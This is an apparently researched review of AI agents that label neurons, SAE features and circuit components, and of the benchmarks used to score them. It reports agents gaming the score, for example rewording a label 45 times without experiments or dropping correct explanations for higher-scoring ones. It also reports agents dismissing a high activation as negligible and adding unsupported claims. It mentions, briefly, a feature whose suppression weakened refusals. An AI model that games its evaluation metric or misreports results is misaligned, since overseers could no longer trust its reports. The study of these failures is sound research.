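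MAIA also made mistakes of its own. When a generated picture activated the neuron more than any top exemplar, MAIA sometimes took that picture as the answer and stopped. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that produced a very high activation and submitted a label that described the scene far too precisely. It should have tried other underwater scenes, and some scenes above water, to find out which part of the picture mattered.

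In the underwater case, MAIA showed confirmation bias and relied on a single image. The blind descriptions did not prevent this, because MAIA can learn from them what is in a picture, but they can't make it generate another. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs a person to help it avoid such errors. They give examples but no error rate, so it's impossible to say how much supervision MAIA would need.

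### Cheaper methods on a stricter test

A label that fits what excites a neuron most may still describe the neuron poorly. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to huskies and moderately to all other dogs. "Huskies in snow" may describe its top exemplars perfectly but miss most of what it responds to. "Animals" also fits the top exemplars, but it is too broad because the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses. "Dogs" is a better label than either.

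Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a measure that takes this into account. They computed the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across the whole ImageNet validation set:

ρ = average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c).

Here a is the activation on an image, c is the probability that the image contains the concept, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. A label that predicted the activations perfectly would score 1, and an irrelevant one about 0. "Huskies in snow" scores lower because the neuron also responds to other dogs, and "animals" scores lower because the neuron doesn't respond to cats and horses.

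Having people check every image for one label would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by choosing 90 images per label, mainly those where the neuron's activation was high and the concept seemed to be present. They then corrected the average for this skewed selection. Two online workers judged each image.

In a trial, such workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, mistaken sightings of a rare concept, such as a geyser that appears in only one image in 1,000, will far outnumber real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the workers' votes with an initial estimate of how likely each image was to contain the concept. One version assumed a 1% chance for every image, and the other took its estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

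They compared five methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, which is newer and cheaper than GPT-4V.

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% estimate | ResNet-50, SigLIP estimate | ViT, 1% estimate | ViT, SigLIP estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
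| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

MAIA ranked last on ResNet-50 and third on the transformer. Overall, it was level with INVERT, which picks a label from the dataset's categories, and Describe-and-Dissect, which uses language models to describe a neuron's top exemplars. The standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, so the gap between MAIA and Linear Explanations is fairly clear. The gap between MAIA and CLIP-Dissect is less certain when the scores don't use SigLIP's estimates.

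*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduces a method that uses CLIP to find words that match the images a neuron responds to. The paper reports that the method labels every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng's later paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which suits neurons that respond to unrelated things. For example, it describes one ResNet-50 neuron as 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument, plus a small remainder. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "lobster", and MILAN, another labelling method, labelled it "human hands".

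Linear Explanations won the crowdsourced comparison even though it could use only one concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it was the only method designed to fit the neuron's whole range of activations. They suspect that the language-model methods produced overly specific labels because they focused on the highest activations. These methods were also less consistent, producing some excellent descriptions and some very poor ones.

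The ranking needs some caution because Oikarinen and Weng also worked on the crowdsourced study, so they were testing their own methods against competitors. The winning version of Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP, which also supplied half of the estimates used in the scoring. However, this version still won with the 1% estimate, and Describe-and-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng also helped develop, had the lowest average. The workers weren't experts, which may have favoured simple labels over technical ones.

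None of the methods described the neurons well. MAIA's correlation of 0.12 means that its labels accounted for under 2% of the variation in activation (0.12² ≈ 0.014). The workers' mistakes lower the scores somewhat, and no single concept could fully describe a neuron that responds to both lobsters and wind instruments. Still, these labels would usually be a poor guide to how a neuron responds to an ordinary image.

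The study did not include human-written labels, so it doesn't overturn the earlier comparison. The eight researchers started from the same task description as MAIA and might have scored just as badly on this measure. In both studies, MAIA did better than MILAN, an older one-shot labeller. In a preliminary automated test on ResNet-50 by Oikarinen and colleagues, MAIA scored 0.14 and MILAN 0.09. MAIA's experiments may well give it an advantage over MILAN without making up for aiming at the wrong target. A method that aims to explain the whole range of activations can do better than MAIA without running any experiments.

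On its first run, MAIA also produced no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the 100 from the transformer, so the experimenters had to run it again on those. Including the repeats, it cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the transformer neurons. At the ResNet-50 rate, labelling all 2,048 neurons in that model's last block would cost about $1,330.

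A newer method may combine the two approaches. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes descriptions over several rounds and keeps those with the highest activation scores. The published examples compare it with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT by AUC, the chance that a picture of the described concept activates the neuron more than an unrelated picture does. The label "king penguin" scored 0.99, but "organ" scored 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Choosing descriptions by activation score could also bring back the problem that Oikarinen and colleagues identified.

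### Running the agent on open models

Oikarinen and colleagues first tried to avoid GPT-4o's cost by running MAIA on three open VLMs with between 7 and 19 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 Vision. None worked well. The models wrote code that would not run, lost track of images in long prompts, and accepted only one image at a time. The researchers thought this was because developers had trained the models to answer questions about images, not to plan and program.

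By 2026 an open model of similar size could run the whole loop. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA, with Qwen3-VL-8B on their own hardware. They used it to name the SAE features that served as concepts in their concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that base each decision on a set of concepts a person can read.

Stammer and colleagues first selected the SAE features that a given classifier needed, because running an agent on all 8,192 would be expensive. This left about 34 features for a set of ten everyday categories and 447 for skin lesions. The agent then had up to 25 rounds to name each feature. They prompted it to check whether the feature depended on shape, texture, colour, one part of an object or the background, for instance by recolouring a picture and measuring the activation again.

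The small model did have less evidence than the original MAIA. The exemplar images would not fit into its context, so it received a written summary of the top four instead. The prompt also allowed it to answer immediately if that summary seemed decisive, in which case OpenMAIA was in effect a one-shot labeller working from text instead of images.

Stammer and colleagues looked at five randomly chosen features from each of six image datasets, using the ten images that activated each feature most. Most were easy to recognise, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head". But the agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of its images probably showed chainsaw handles. The feature picked out a consistent shape, roughly a handle on a machine, but the agent's name was too narrow.

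This is much the same mistake as MAIA's underwater label, made by a different model with better image tools. The instructions may be partly responsible. If the agent has not finished after 25 rounds, OpenMAIA prompts it for a description that is "very specific" and gives "dogs running on the grass" as better than "dog". That is good advice if the grass affects the neuron's response, but it encourages an agent that hasn't tested this to guess.

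Stammer and colleagues did not measure how many of the labels were correct, and they recommend that a person check each one. Their work shows that a small open model can now produce labels, but not that the labels are good. It also doesn't settle whether agents do better on SAE features than on neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues thought they probably do, because a feature more often stands for a single concept.

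## Labelling and finding features in language models

In language models, agents mostly work on SAE features rather than neurons. An agent can try to work out what a given feature responds to, as MAIA does for a neuron in a vision model. It can also start with a concept, such as Portuguese text, and look for the feature that represents it, which may be one of more than 100,000 in a single layer.

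How well agents seem to label features depends heavily on how the labels are scored. In a study that included human experts, an agent roughly tied with a one-shot pipeline, and the experts came last, largely because an LLM judge misapplied the experts' labels. Other groups report that agents' labels beat one-shot labels, but usually on measures similar to those the agents had used to revise their work. When asked to find a feature, agents in 2026 usually come across a good candidate but don't always choose it.

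### How Delphi labels and scores a feature

Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, is the standard one-shot pipeline. It records where each feature is active in a large body of text, and a language model labels the feature from some of the passages that activate it. An LLM judge, which is given the label but not the activations, helps to score the label in two ways.

The detection score measures how well the judge can use the label to predict whether a whole sentence activates the feature. The fuzzing score tests the label on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The judge sees a sentence with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

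If the label is "names of months", the judge in a detection test should accept "The shop reopens in March" and reject "The troops march at dawn". On fuzzing, it should accept the sentence about the shop if "March" is marked and reject it if "shop" is marked. A vaguer label, such as "sentences about dates", might do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't specify which word matters. If half of the examples activate the feature, guessing scores 50%.

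Both scores concern the text that a feature responds to. Neither tests what the feature does to the model's output.

### Where Delphi's labels fail

The check of 50 Gemma 2 labels mentioned earlier comes from an autumn 2025 study by Parkhamchuk and Payne for SPAR, an AI alignment research programme. They compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE with human-written ones. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect the feature had on the output.

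Nineteen labels failed on at least one of these criteria.

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input, although the feature seemed to be mainly about what the model would write next.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days and times when 14 would have been enough.
- Two were false. Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings", but it responds to tokens that end in "u".

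With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the criteria, since someone who wants a rough guide to a feature may not mind a long label.

### An agent against Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write its own test sentences, steer the model and score its drafts with Delphi's measures. Its most useful tool tested a hypothesis with four kinds of sentence: some that should activate the feature, some that shouldn't, pairs that differed in one respect, and sentences designed to disprove it. In one case, the agent used sentences about music videos to work out that a feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to video in general.

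The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature and corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but it responds to nouns connected with television.

On average, though, the agent was no better. The comparison covered 27 features, which interpretability researchers also labelled. The researchers could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

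| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

The third score, which uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), barely differs between the experts, the agent and Delphi. The 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent is too small to mean much on 27 features. The study's summary makes the experts look worse than they were, because it compares their detection score of 58%, rather than their overall average of 67.6%, with the overall averages of the agent and Delphi.

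### How a careful label loses points

One of the 27 features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. According to the human label, which scored 59%, the feature responds to "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date".

The human label covers everything Delphi's does, plus two other phrases, so a careful judge should have done about as well with either. If half of the test sentences activated the feature and the judge correctly rejected all the others, a score of 59% would mean that it recognised only 18% of the activating sentences, since (100% + 18%)/2 = 59%. Almost all of the activating sentences must have contained "so far", or Delphi's label would not have scored so well. Alternatively, the judge may have accepted ordinary sentences that happened to contain "so" or "to". In both cases it misapplied the label.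 Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in the human labels confused the judge.

Another human label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5% on detection, so reversing all the judge's answers would have given 69.5%. Something in the label misled the judge, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand.

In a third case, an expert noticed that a feature predicts an upcoming word related to applications. That may be the most useful fact about the feature, but a label based on it could hardly have scored well, because the judge couldn't determine from it which sentences to accept. The expert's label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

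The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, while the agent could check its drafts against the score. The experts' average of 67.6% is therefore a poor measure of how well they understood the features. The study also doesn't establish that they understood the features better than the agent did. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better, but they base this on their own choice of criteria.

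### How the agent came to chase the score

In one run, the agent spent five rounds testing four hypotheses, then reworded its label 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without running another experiment. In several other runs, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It also forgot earlier findings during long runs, which Parkhamchuk and Payne partly fixed by letting it save notes.

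The researchers had given the agent a steering tool to catch features that mainly affect the output, which they estimated were about 15% of all features. The agent rarely used it, because nothing it learned from steering raised its detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's.

A simple script that tried several labelling strategies in turn and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every method they tried drifted towards gaming the score instead of explaining the feature.

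### The case for a score ceiling

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be performing nearly as well as the SAE allows. Many SAE features don't correspond to a single concept, so no short label can predict all their activations. The strongest activations often fit a clear pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

To look for a ceiling, they sorted the features by how much of their total activation came from a single token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% on the five most concentrated features and 76.7% on the five most diffuse. Diffuse features seem harder to label, though five features per group is a very small sample.

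They rightly call this weak evidence for a ceiling. The best of three attempts isn't the best possible label, and the script's success suggests that neither Delphi nor the agent had reached a limit. The experts' low scores add little support, because a ceiling would stop good labels from scoring very high but wouldn't push them far below simpler ones.

The study also used only one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write Delphi's labels, run the agent and judge the labels. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. A stronger judge might have interpreted the human label for "so far" correctly, and a stronger agent might have made better use of its tools. Scoring the same labels with several judges would help show how much of the supposed ceiling comes from the features and how much from Haiku.

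### Agents that beat one-shot labels

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much better results for SAGE, an agent that used GPT-5. They compared its labels for 120 features from three language models with one-shot labels that GPT-5 wrote using Neuronpedia's method. SAGE starts with four hypotheses about a feature. It writes a test sentence for each, measures the feature's activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis.

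Han and colleagues measured generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the feature's strongest exemplar. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the activations a model predicts from the label and the actual activations on other text. On average across the layers they tested, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

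One feature helps explain why the gains differ so much. Under its one-shot label, the feature responds to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Sentences written from the broader label would often use "won't" and fail to activate the feature, so the narrower label has much better generative accuracy.

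Generative accuracy doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. If the feature had responded to every contraction, sentences written from the label "can't" would still have activated it. That mistake would lower predictive accuracy, where SAGE's gains were much smaller. SAGE also revises its hypotheses by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, which is very close to what generative accuracy measures.

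Some of its labels would also fail a test of readability. One begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy".

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report consistent gains from an agent that starts with a one-shot label and revises it up to four times. The agent scores every version on seven measures, including its own variants of detection and fuzzing, and ranks the versions by their average position across them. A revised label ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

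These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the one-shot label competed against four revised ones. If all five were equally likely to win, a revised label would win 80% of the time, and the one-shot label would win on 60 of 300 features. The one-shot label won on 62 with Gemini, and more than a third of the time with GPT-4o mini.

Revision may still improve the labels. The revised labels often resemble one another, so they may tend to do well or badly together, and an equally good one-shot label might then win more than 20% of the time. Comparing the first and final labels directly on new text would settle whether revision helps, which the win rates can't do.

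The measures have problems too. Detection used only five activating and five non-activating examples. For fuzzing, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando marked one or two tokens at random and gave the label credit if the judge said those tokens were responsible for the activation. Random tokens usually aren't, so an accurate label can lose points when the judge answers correctly. Four of the five labels for the French feature scored zero.

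Revision can also make a label worse. One feature responded to code and equations, and also to scientific writing. All four revised labels for it ranked below the one-shot label, and revision had added odd details about Spanish word forms to some of them. However, the system did flag the feature as having more than one meaning instead of settling on a single label.

### Explaining what a feature does to the output

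*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, a newer agent that addresses the output features Delphi misses. DAFI is designed to write three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

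Liu and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features from Gemma-2-2B, using only features for which both descriptions had passed their tests. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for 29% of the features, differed but had a clear connection for 64% (tourism and Malibu, for example), and had no clear connection for the other 7%. One feature in the last group responds to the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst".

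A description of the input that activates a feature is often incomplete, probably for many more features than the seven in 50 that Parkhamchuk and Payne counted as failures. But the 71% figure doesn't mean that 71% of ordinary labels are wrong. Someone who knows that a feature responds to tourism would not be surprised to see it promote Malibu.

DAFI's input score combines how often the feature activates on prompts that should activate it with how often it stays inactive on near misses, which should not. It therefore penalises labels that are too narrow as well as too broad. If a feature responds to all contractions but its label is "can't", a near miss containing "won't" will activate it and lower the score. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. On a similar score for output descriptions, DAFI reached 66.7% and Token Change, a one-shot method, reached 27.8%.

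DAFI had an advantage because it could use these same scores to revise its work for up to ten rounds. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, is a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues gave it the same scoring program and, in one version of the test, an unlimited budget. It scored 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs, though on only 25 features and with about 17 times as many tokens. DAFI's lead over other methods on inputs therefore shrinks or disappears when the other method can also use the scores.

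The agent can also save notes on revisions that worked. After it did this for 120 features, the share of new features for which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%. The notes may contain good advice about investigating features, or they may only help the agent write descriptions that the judge will pass.

Some evidence suggests that the judge is sound. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated DAFI's descriptions of the connection between input and output for 40 features, without seeing the automated scores. Their ratings correlated with those scores at 0.81 and 0.78. This is better support than Han and colleagues or Marin-Llobet and Ferrando offer for their label scores, but it covers only one of the three descriptions.

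### Searching for features with statistics

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system has a second agent that looks for features matching a concept. To find features related to Spanish, for example, it compares groups of prompts in Spanish and other languages. It records how strongly each feature activates on each prompt, then tests whether the feature activates more strongly in one group than in the rest. It corrects for the large number of tests, drops features with only a small difference, and has a language model screen those that remain.

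The statistical search produced 8,353 candidate features for five language families, and the language model kept 69 of them. Those 69 were more active on text in the right languages than on random text. The result gives little indication of how many good features the screening threw away.

A separate test on a small model trained on Python code shows some of what the search misses. Other researchers had already identified by hand four neurons that help the model close quotation marks correctly. The agent found two of them. One that it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so that neuron didn't distinguish the groups of prompts. The agent's results depend on the user's choice of groups, much as the results of activation patching depend on the choice of the second prompt.

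Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also asked the agent to find a feature related to explosives. When they suppressed that feature, the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one. They showed this on only a few prompts. They withheld the feature's number because others could use it to weaken the model's safeguards.

### A benchmark for finding features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten agents could find features without a ready-made statistical search. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or job postings, and one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent has to choose one of the 131,072 features in that layer's SAE. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which features respond most, or measure particular candidates.

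Three scores contribute equally to the result. The first depends on how prominent the chosen feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2r₀ / (r + r₀).

Here r is the average position of the agent's feature, and r₀ is the average position of a reference feature for the same concept. Position 1 is the most active, and an agent that chooses the reference feature scores 100.

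The activation score is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), where AUC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a text that isn't about it. For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the steered output expresses the concept. The score is 100 × (T − T₀)/4, where T is the rating for the chosen feature and T₀ is the higher of the ratings for unsteered output and output steered in a random direction. Negative results count as zero for both scores.

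| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Kimi K3's lead over Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Luna came last of the ten. Models that are stronger in general tended to do better here.

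Tan and colleagues call the reference features "Expert" and conclude that agents remain well behind the expert baseline, although no person took the test. They drew some reference features from Neuronpedia's published examples and chose the rest themselves, using the same texts that they later used for scoring. One would expect that procedure to produce a near-perfect activation score. They also fixed the steering strength for the reference features in advance, while the strength for an agent's feature had to pass a check that the text stayed coherent. This difference may explain part of the gap in steering.

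The overall score can hide how well a feature did on individual measures. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated Portuguese from the other texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the reference's 85.0. But the feature's average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was about 4 (100 × 26/656). This pulled its overall score down to 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the reference.

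Sol's feature may nevertheless be the better detector of Portuguese. The reference feature had an activation of 33.7 on one of Sol's test texts, an English passage about the Portuguese language, but only 21.0 on a passage written in Portuguese. Sol's feature had activations of 0 and 7.0 on the same texts. The benchmark includes similarly misleading texts, but the reference feature passed on all of them, perhaps because Tan and colleagues had checked it against those texts when they chose it.

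On a task about property listings, most runs by three of the agents ended with a feature that steered far better than the reference. The rating gain was 0.90 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.39 for the reference. However, the model's output broke down in about a third of cases, which the steering score doesn't directly penalise.

The agents also clearly misread some of their own results. In one run of the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 compared matching sentences in three languages. Its chosen feature activated more strongly on English (4.5) than on Portuguese (3.8), but the agent submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms. It was right to test a patient history with no symptoms, but it got a very high activation of 70.3 and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

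Yet Opus 5 handled the task about cats very well. One candidate feature responded strongly to a sentence about a cat, so Opus 5 tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to both, so it was detecting the letters "cat". Opus 5 rejected it and chose the reference feature, which barely reacted to either phrase.

Opus 5 chose the reference feature in 25 of its 60 runs. In another 27 it measured the reference feature but chose something else, and in five it saw the feature in a list but never tested it. In the other three it never came across the feature. GPT-4 had trouble on FIND because it searched too little, but more searching would rarely have led Opus 5 to a reference feature it hadn't already seen.

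## Explaining the parts of a circuit

Once researchers have located a circuit, someone has to work out and describe what each part does. The parts are attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each word position separately. An agent that takes over this step receives a list of the parts and some sentences on which the model performs the task.

Suppose the agent is studying head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2, one of the name movers that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the final word, the head attends mostly to "Mary". The logit lens, a tool that reads a component's output as if it were the model's prediction, also gives "Mary". But these results fit several explanations of what the head does. It might select the person who receives a gift, the first name in the sentence, or the name that occurs only once. Changing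 the opening to "When John and Mary" would test whether the head selects the first name.

In 2026, two groups tested how well agents explain the parts of a circuit. Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations with those in published studies and found that this comparison was unreliable. The other group built a benchmark of circuits with known answers, on which the best models usually identified a part's general type but correctly described its function much less often.

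Both tests assume that the circuit given to the agent is the right one, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives reason to doubt. The study replaced some components of reference circuits with components from outside them, then ranked the results by faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output. The circuit that performed worse on new examples sometimes ranked higher. An agent could accurately describe every part of such a circuit and still explain the wrong mechanism.

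### An agent against six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave their Claude Opus 4.1 agent six circuits that other researchers had already explained.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | Complete the Mary-and-John sentence | 18 |
| Recipient | Pythia-160M | The same | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 12 |
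| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Complete "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" with "O" | 8 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Recall which colour an object in a list had | 27 |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 61 |

The agent started with one component's attention pattern and logit-lens results, then repeatedly formed hypotheses and ran experiments. A separate prompt then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 judged how well the descriptions matched the published ones, and Haklay and colleagues measured how often components were placed in the published groups.

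By these measures the agent looked competitive with the human experts, but one-shot labelling with the same model did about as well. Either the agent learned little from the extra experiments, or the scoring couldn't detect what it had learned. Haklay and colleagues found three problems with the scoring.

### Doubtful expert labels

The scoring treats the published explanation as correct, but that explanation may sometimes be wrong, so an agent could lose marks for correctly describing a mislabelled head.

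The entity-tracking circuit may contain several such heads. Its published explanation labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the object in the box that the question asks about and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues checked each of these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples. Under the logit lens, five gave a wrong object from the prompt as their top prediction in more than half of the examples.

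The other 28 labels may still be right. A head can give most of its attention to an uninformative word and still copy the right object with the rest. The label may also describe the heads' combined effect better than what each head does. But head 24.5 attended most to the correct object 17% of the time and to a wrong one 66% of the time, so an agent studying it would have good reason not to call it a value fetcher.

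Some heads may also need more than one label. The published entity-tracking explanation lists head 11.23 in three groups, but the agent's grouping prompt specifies one function per group and has no option for a head with several. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) splits each head in a small Llama model into its main directions, labels the top three with a one-shot pipeline, and reports that one head can have several interpretations.

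Some of the roles researchers assign to attention heads may go beyond the evidence. Researchers often assign a head a role because removing it damages performance on the task, they can read the relevant information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether a head that passes these tests can also carry its supposed computation into another prompt.

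One head in the language model Qwen seemed to help with adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But in a control, copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head was therefore passing on something broader than "add", and a researcher who skipped the control would probably have mislabelled it.

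No head Quirke tested passed all four tests, although the full transfer test covered only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task. An agent that copies the usual human methods will have the same weakness, and comparing its labels with those of people who used these methods won't reveal it.

### The score ignores the experiments

Two explanations can match the published one equally well even if only one is based on evidence. Haklay and colleagues' agent tested its ideas on new sentences, which the one-shot system couldn't do, but the score did not account for this difference.

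A judge that compares the agent's description with the published one may also give no credit for new findings. The agent tried head 9.9 on sentences about a company sending a proposal to a client, and concluded that the head works only for people's names. The published description doesn't mention this limit. If the agent is right, it has added to the original study, but the judge can only treat the addition as irrelevant or wrong.

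The agent's reports also need checking because they can include claims its experiments don't support. After describing its results for head 9.9, the agent added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions are predictable. None of its experiments were related to this claim. Grading the process would mean reading the agent's code and evidence as well as its conclusion.

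### What Claude already knew

The Mary-and-John circuit is one of the best-known results in interpretability, and Claude Opus 4.1 had learned it in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the circuit without web access, it named the heads and their roles. The printed answer covers five of the six published groups and places all 16 heads from those groups correctly. It also wrongly lists two heads as duplicate detectors.

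GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It wrongly credited the work to Anthropic and described head 10.7 as suppressing the wrong name, but the published study found that the head suppresses the right one.

The agent's work gave little sign of this. While analysing the heads, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original study's terms. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published explanation perfectly, even though the model could recall it. A researcher who looked only for copied phrases or perfect scores would have missed the problem.

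Guessing can also help an agent explain a circuit. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but it outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. It suggested that early heads link objects to boxes, and later heads find the right box and copy its contents. Anyone who knows how language models work could suggest this without running an experiment. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and many of those involve copying a word from earlier in the text, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

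### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

At α = 0 Claude saw the real data, and at α = 1 it saw only the shuffled numbers. If it were only reciting the published answer, its score should have stayed the same at every α. Instead, the scores of both the agent and the one-shot system fell sharply once α went above 0.7, which rules out pure recitation, at least on this circuit.

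The scores barely changed at lower noise levels, which is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still gets about 0.36, while a random word gets about 0.54. If the random word changes between sentences and the correct name always ranks second, an attentive reader can still see the pattern. Claude may have spotted this pattern, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise hid.

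Even the drop at high noise doesn't show that Claude could have worked out the circuit without having read about it. Claude's instructions were to base its conclusions only on the experimental results. A model that followed them would give a wrong answer when the evidence was nonsense, even if it remembered the right one. With good evidence, it could still use that memory to choose which hypothesis to try first.

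Testing Claude without any evidence would help to separate the two. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which discusses the same risk in another field, recommends reporting how well a model does without the method under test. For circuits, this would mean asking Claude for the role of each head without showing it any results, then scoring the answers as usual. If Claude scored higher when given the results, the improvement would have to come from the evidence.

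### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model.

An attention head has one set of weights that decides where it looks (the KQ circuit) and another that decides what it writes (the OV circuit). The test swaps each set separately and measures how much the model's predictions change:

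dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the predictions before and after a swap are identical, and grows as they differ more. The two swaps can give very different results. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, two "negative" name movers attend to names much as the ordinary ones do but write the opposite. Swapping where a negative and an ordinary name mover attend should therefore change the predictions little, while swapping what they write should change them a lot.

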